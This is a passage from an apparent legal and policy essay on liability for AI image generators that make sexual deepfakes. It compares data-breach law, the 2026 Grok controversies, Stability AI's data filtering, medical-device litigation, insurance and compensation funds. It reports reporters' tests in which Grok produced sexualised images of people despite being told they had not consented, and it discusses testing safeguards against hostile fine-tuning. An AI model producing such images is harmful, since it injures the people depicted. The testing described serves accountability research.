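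Disclosure can reduce identity theft because people who are warned can cancel their cards, and because companies want to avoid the embarrassment. Only the second effect would carry over well to image tools. A girl who learned that somebody had made a fake nude image of her could ask for its removal, but she would have no equivalent of cancelling a card to prevent more images. A company hosting a generator would also have to identify her before warning her, which would mean running facial recognition on the people in every upload. Public reports of how often users got past the filters wouldn't require identifying anyone, and might still embarrass companies into improving the filters.

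Evidence on lawsuits is less direct. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010. A company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Lawyers seem to prefer cases with financial losses, so people whose main injury is distress may have trouble finding one, which is a reason to give them a fixed sum in damages.

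Romanosky also found, in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), that a typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, which was roughly what it spent on security in a year. If this is right, many companies had little financial reason to spend more, and a duty of reasonable care backed only by small or unlikely damages had not changed that. The study measured what incidents cost, not how companies responded to lawsuits, so it can't show how larger awards would have affected security spending.

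### Where the comparison breaks down

A company that suffers a breach is usually a victim too. It has to repair its systems and may lose customers, so it has some reason to prevent the next attack even without liability. The lower courts in *Dittman* relied on this when they refused to impose a duty. An image service may have the opposite incentive, because abusive users also pay for subscriptions and credits. Liability therefore matters more for image tools, because the company has fewer other reasons to take care.

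Data holders also know whose data they hold. UPMC had a list of 62,000 employees, had required them to supply the information and could write to each of them. A model developer usually has no relationship with the people in the pictures and can't name them, warn them or ask for their consent. The possible claimants include anyone who has ever appeared in a photograph. Courts that worry about liability without a clear limit will find a duty to all these people harder to accept than an employer's duty to its staff.

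The comparison also understates the responsibility of a company that hosts a generator. UPMC left data where a thief could take it, but the thief stole and misused it. A hosted generator makes the harmful picture itself, at a point when the company could refuse the request. A better comparison would be a bank that transferred money on request without checking anyone's identity.

Safeguards on image tools can also limit what lawful users can do, whereas encryption doesn't stop a hotel from letting rooms, and honest guests barely notice it. A court that applied the *Wyndham* test to image tools would have to count that loss against the safeguards, which courts have rarely had to do in breach cases.

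### When an image service leaks

Data-breach law applies directly when an image service loses control of its own files. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator with a nudification function. His account in the AI Incident Database describes 93,485 images and text files stored without a password or encryption. The small sample he examined included pornographic images, some of which appeared to show very young people. OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) also describes deepfakes of celebrities. The text files recorded users' prompts with links to the results.

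Fowler later found a larger leak at another generator, MagicEdit. BeyondMachines' *AI Image generator MagicEdit leaks over 1 million images* reports that 1,099,985 records were accessible, again without a password, and that nearly all the files he sampled were pornographic. Other services that collect photographs of strangers have the same problem. ClarityCheck, a people-search site, told users that their image searches were private and secure, but it had left more than 9 million image files exposed, including photographs of children, according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (2026).

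Fowler saw no user data in the GenNomis files, but the people most at risk from such a leak are those in the pictures, most of whom were never customers. Under the reasoning in *Dittman*, the operator would owe them reasonable care because it chose to store the images. Their standing to sue in federal court would be less certain, because if only a researcher opened the database, the pictures may be more like TransUnion's unsent reports than like numbers posted on the dark web.

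California's fixed sum would probably not be available. The law protects any California resident, customer or not, but it covers only certain kinds of information, such as social security numbers, medical records and account passwords. It excludes ordinary photographs unless a company uses or stores them for facial recognition. A woman could therefore claim nothing under this law if a generator leaked a fake nude picture of her, although she could claim up to $799 if it leaked her password.

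European law has no such gap, because a realistic picture of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not it is genuine. The operator would have to prove that its security was appropriate, which is nearly impossible for a database with no password. A claimant would still have to find out that her picture was in the database.

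## What liability has changed in practice, and proposals for mixed rules

Data-breach law has existed for twenty years, long enough for its effects to show. The rules on sexual deepfakes are much newer and courts have rarely applied them, but several image tools have already changed, and outsiders can tell when. Comparing the dates of those changes with the dates of the lawsuits gives some idea of whether liability caused the changes.

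### Grok in 2026

xAI restricted Grok's image tools in stages, and journalists and campaigners tested them along the way.

| Date | Change or test result | Pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users can make images through Grok on X | A week of worldwide press coverage |
| 14 January | X says it has blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, a British investigation |
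| 14–16 January | The chatbot still makes them for 45 of 55 prompts | St. Clair's suit, filed on the 15th |
| 27–28 January | It makes them for 29 of 43 prompts | First class action, EU investigation |
| 9 March | A Dutch nonprofit makes a sexualised video from one photograph | Irish investigation, the nonprofit's own suit |
| April | Grok's own app refuses to undress women | Dutch court order, more American suits |
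| Early September | Grok has changed in Minnesota | Minnesota's ban, in force since 1 August |

The first two changes came before anyone had sued, although xAI's lawyers could presumably see lawsuits coming. Regulators, politicians and the press all demanded action in the same fortnight, and nothing on record shows how much each contributed. The threat of removal from app stores may have mattered most. The Jerusalem Post reports that American lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, which could have cost the company far more than a typical damages award. X does not attribute the changes to any of this pressure. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which X said it "acted promptly to tighten its protections" after some users found ways to misuse the tool.

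The January restrictions were also narrow. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app stayed open to people who didn't pay. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other and telling it that the person shown had not agreed to the edit. The results in the table come from the fuller version in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 17 of the first 45 cases where Grok complied, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok's public account on X had meanwhile stopped producing such images in large numbers, so the restriction worked where X applied it.

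The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the tests don't show whether Grok would have produced it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts. Their developers had evidently adopted stricter designs without first losing a case like the ones against xAI.

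Offlimits, the nonprofit that made the video in March, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February and won an injunction 50 days later. xAI told the court that strict safeguards had been working since 20 January, but Offlimits made its video the same day the company denied that such content was possible. The court prohibited Grok from undressing people in images without their explicit consent if they live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that this amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live.

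The order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million according to Golunova (2026) in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, so a defendant would reach the cap after 100 days. The April result from the Tech Transparency Project's app store tests fits the theory that the order made xAI strengthen its safeguards. But the city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee had also sued in March, several investigations were under way, and the two groups of testers had run different tests.

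The Minnesota change is the best evidence that liability affected a design. Bad publicity would have given xAI a reason to change Grok everywhere, but this change appeared in one state, soon after that state introduced new penalties. Both victims and the attorney general can sue under the law, so it isn't possible to say which worried xAI more. An appeals court suspended the law in October. If xAI then restored the feature in Minnesota, that would strengthen the case that the law caused the change, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether it did.

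### Sites that closed or moved

San Francisco's suit has the clearest results of any action against nudification sites, since ten of the 16 sites it named went offline or became unavailable in California within ten months. A site that only blocks Californians can still serve everyone else. Such sites often close and reopen, so some of the ten might have disappeared anyway. A fair test would compare the 16 sites with similar ones the city did not sue.

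Other closures had little to do with damages. DeepNude, an early undressing app with more than 95,000 active users according to Ding and colleagues, closed in June 2019, within days of a press report. Copies of the software soon circulated without its creator's involvement. MrDeepFakes, the largest forum for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and blamed the withdrawal of a service provider. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, and journalists were about to name a man they had identified as an administrator. The provider has never publicly explained its decision, so any of these pressures may have been decisive.

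The evidence that payment companies changed practice is more direct. Civitai banned models of real people just after losing its card processor and said that payment companies had required the ban. The processors may have been worried about their own liability. If so, the law influenced Civitai through them, which is how liability for firms that serve a judgment-proof defendant is supposed to work.

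### Stable Diffusion's changing filters

Stability AI changed its training data several times before anyone sued it over sexual images. In September 2022, a month after the first release, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked the White House to act on the model, partly because people were using it to make pornography of real people. In November the company released version 2.0. It had used a classifier to score each training image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and had dropped every image that scored above 0.1. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual images. His comment suggests that the company was worried about child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't show whether the company feared lawsuits, new laws or the harm itself.

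Users objected, and within two weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised to 0.98. It said the first setting had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. SDXL, released in 2023, was apparently trained on sexual content again. The company said it had filtered explicit images again for version 3, in 2024. Users complained that this version produced distorted bodies, and many blamed the filter.

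User demand therefore explains the relaxation of the filters better than any legal event does. The class action did not include Stability AI until July 2026, more than three years after the decisions it challenges. A lawsuit that late can compensate victims and influence the next release, but it could have affected earlier releases only if the company had anticipated it.

### When suppliers leave

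People who oppose liability for developers often predict that it will end useful products along with harmful ones. The best evidence for this comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to implant makers as a very small part of their business. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and many patients sued DuPont instead. Other suppliers saw the risk and stopped selling to makers of every kind of implant.

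Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare patenting in types of technology that consisted largely of implants with patenting in other types. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products that had caused the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the rest.

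A fall in demand from frightened patients could also have reduced patenting, but it would have affected foreign firms too, because they sold to the same patients. Foreign firms could buy polymers abroad more easily, and patenting by American firms fell significantly even compared with theirs. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because most of its customers were in other industries.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered after four or five years, although the paper treats this part of its evidence as only illustrative. It estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but doesn't subtract the benefit of any injuries that the withdrawal prevented.

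The developer of a general image model is in a similar position to DuPont. It supplies many small businesses, some of which would go bankrupt if victims sued them, and the victims would then turn to the developer. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where this could happen. But DuPont's withdrawal was harmful because the implants were valuable, and losing nudification services would not do the same harm. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw from just that market by refusing requests to undress people in images. The developer of an open-weight model can't choose its customers, so it has to filter the model for everyone or not release it.

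### When liability made products safer

A later study by the same economists is more encouraging. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and examined large groups of lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. These cases lasted about seven years on average. While a case was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device in the same category, and rivals in that category slowed down about half as much. Neither group introduced fewer products in other categories, and the defendants' new product introductions recovered around the second year after a case ended.

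The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and during the lawsuits the companies filed more patents related to safety. The study has no data on how often doctors used each device, so it can't calculate the risk to a patient directly. It concludes that American product liability doesn't substantially reduce investment in innovation overall.

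The two studies suggest that the effects of liability depend heavily on whom victims can sue. Device makers controlled the design and earned the profits, so they could respond by making safer products. The polymer suppliers controlled neither the implants nor their testing, and stopping sales was the easiest way to reduce their risk. On this evidence, making the host of an image generator liable is more likely to produce better filters, while making everyone upstream liable is more likely to reduce supply.

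Device makers may also have delayed safer designs because they feared that plaintiffs would use the changes as evidence against the old designs. Such delay would be worse for image tools, since a company can change a filter in a day and users can make more pictures each day it waits. American evidence rules already limit the use of later improvements as evidence, but the study suggests that companies don't entirely trust that protection.

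### What insurers will cover

Insurance could let a small developer survive a claim that would otherwise ruin it. Most American businesses buy a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A claim over a sexual deepfake fits the last category best, because many courts don't count distress alone as bodily injury. But the standard policy has long excluded most claims of this last kind against companies whose business is providing internet content or services, which probably includes the company behind a hosted generator.

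Insurers have also begun to exclude generative AI by name. Verisk, which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One removes cover for any injury arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes it only for personal and advertising injury. The *Financial Times* had reported two months earlier that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but much of it covers mistakes made by business customers' tools, not harm that a user deliberately does to strangers.

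Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims to base premiums on. They also worry about many claims arriving together. Car crashes usually happen independently of each other, but a weakness in a popular model can produce thousands of victims at once. Insurance also can't cover a service that means to cause harm where the law bars insurance for wilful acts, as it does in California.

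Large companies can manage without insurance. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that xAI's parent had set aside that sum by August, though it covers more than Grok. A small developer has no such reserve. If an insurer thought a model had a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim, it would have to charge more than $10,000, and a university group that gives the model away has no sales revenue to pay for it. The group might release the model uninsured or not at all. Selling access to a hosted version would bring in money and make misuse easier to control, but the model would no longer be open.

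### Strict liability for single-purpose tools

The European Parliament proposed a mixed rule in a resolution of October 2020. Operators of AI systems listed as high-risk would have been strictly liable and required to buy insurance. Operators of all other systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The European Commission did not adopt this plan. The plan would have done little for the girl in the invented case, because it covered non-material harm only if the victim could show an economic loss.

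A rule could instead divide image tools by purpose, applying strict liability to tools that exist to undress people and negligence to general ones. In the running example, this gives the right result for both, as long as the nudification service can pay what it owes. The service's operator, and ultimately its customers, would pay for the harm it does. Victims of the general tool would still bear the remaining 3.

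It is hard to decide which tools have a single purpose, because an undressing app can be marketed as a photo editor. A court could give more weight to use than to advertising by looking at what customers paid for and what they made. If the operator had kept no records, the court could presume that the tool's only purpose was undressing people.

The developer of an open-weight base model could comply by taking reasonable care before release and not publishing a version specialised in undressing people. An adapter made for that purpose would fall under the strict rule. Its author may be an anonymous hobbyist who can't pay damages, so the rule would do more good if it also covered businesses that knowingly build the adapter into a product.

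### A presumption of fault

European data protection law already presumes that a company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a weaker presumption for AI generally. Claimants would usually have had to prove a developer's fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree.

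The Dutch case against Grok shows how much the burden of proof can matter. According to Golunova, the court relied on the companies' failure to demonstrate that their safeguards worked. Offlimits needed only enough evidence to raise a justified doubt, which it could get with an ordinary account and a photograph.

The developer pays to keep records, and it also pays damages in some cases where it was careful but can't prove it. Suppose the general tool has moderate safeguards and a 30% chance of failing to prove its care. The developer would expect to pay 30% of the remaining 3 in harm, or 0.9, which would reduce its expected profit from 2 to 1.1. If better records cost 0.2 and cut that chance to 5%, its expected profit would be 1.65, so they are worth keeping. A developer that expected to earn only 0.5 after paying for safeguards would expect to lose money without the records and make 0.15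 with them.

The developer of an open-weight model can't show that its safeguards still work on other people's computers. A fair rule would let the developer rebut the presumption with evidence of what it did before release, such as how it filtered the data and how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. Otherwise the presumption would become strict liability for anyone who publishes weights.

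### A safe harbour for tested safeguards

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would protect developers that adopt a fixed set of safeguards, and Ohio protects companies that follow a recognised security standard. A stronger version of this protection would depend on test results. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Its early versions offered certified developers some protection in personal injury suits.

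Makers of some medical devices have such protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved through its strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices, and that the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with a fall in new products. But a patient injured by an approved design may get nothing. The justification is that an expert agency has examined the evidence, and no agency reviews image generators in this way.

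A test for hosted tools could measure how often the filters fail when someone repeatedly tries to undress generated pictures of adults. For open-weight models, testers could fine-tune a copy for a set number of steps and measure how much of the safeguards' protection remains. In the running example, safeguards on an open release were worth their cost only if at least 29% of their protection survived. The test could require a similar minimum, which a developer would fail if its only safeguard was a restrictive licence.

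Developers would pay for the tests, and victims would bear the harm that certified tools still cause. A public body could test small open models for free, since the results would also help everyone who builds on those models. A certificate should expire, because people will find new ways around old safeguards, and it should not protect a developer that hid a known weakness.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

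The European Parliament had already suggested compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, backed by a fund for victims no policy covered. But insurance doesn't remove the main problem with strict liability for general tools. The tool with moderate safeguards still does 3 of harm, so an insurer would charge at least 3, but the company has only 2 left after paying for the safeguards. Under negligence the premium would be much lower, because the insurer would pay mainly for mistakes.

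Requiring insurance for every model release would exclude hobbyists and many researchers. A legislature could limit the requirement to businesses above a certain revenue, or let a repository buy one policy for the models it hosts. The repository would then have a reason to check uploads, and might reject anything the insurer did not understand. Insurers are currently excluding generative AI, so a compulsory policy may not be available at any price.

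A compensation fund can pay victims without finding anyone at fault. The usual American model is the vaccine programme that Congress created in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The programme gets its money from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, and it caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000. Galasso and Luo mention industry funds as a possible response when liability costs are out of proportion to producers' earnings, and cite vaccines as an example.

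A similar fund would help the girl more than any of the liability rules, because she would have to show only that the picture was of her and that she had not agreed to it, without identifying the model that made it. If the company behind the general tool paid a levy of 1.5, the fund could cover half of the remaining harm, and the company would keep a profit of 0.5. If the levy were above 2, the company would withdraw the tool unless public money made up the difference. Businesses that earn money from image generation could pay the levy, while developers that give their models away could be exempt.

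A flat levy gives companies no reason to improve their filters, since careful and careless companies pay the same. The fund could charge less for tools that do well in tests, and recover its payouts from any company that a court finds negligent. The levy would also make lawful companies pay for harm from pictures made with nudification services that never contribute. Governments could reduce that unfairness by putting the civil penalties they collect into the fund, including any from those services.
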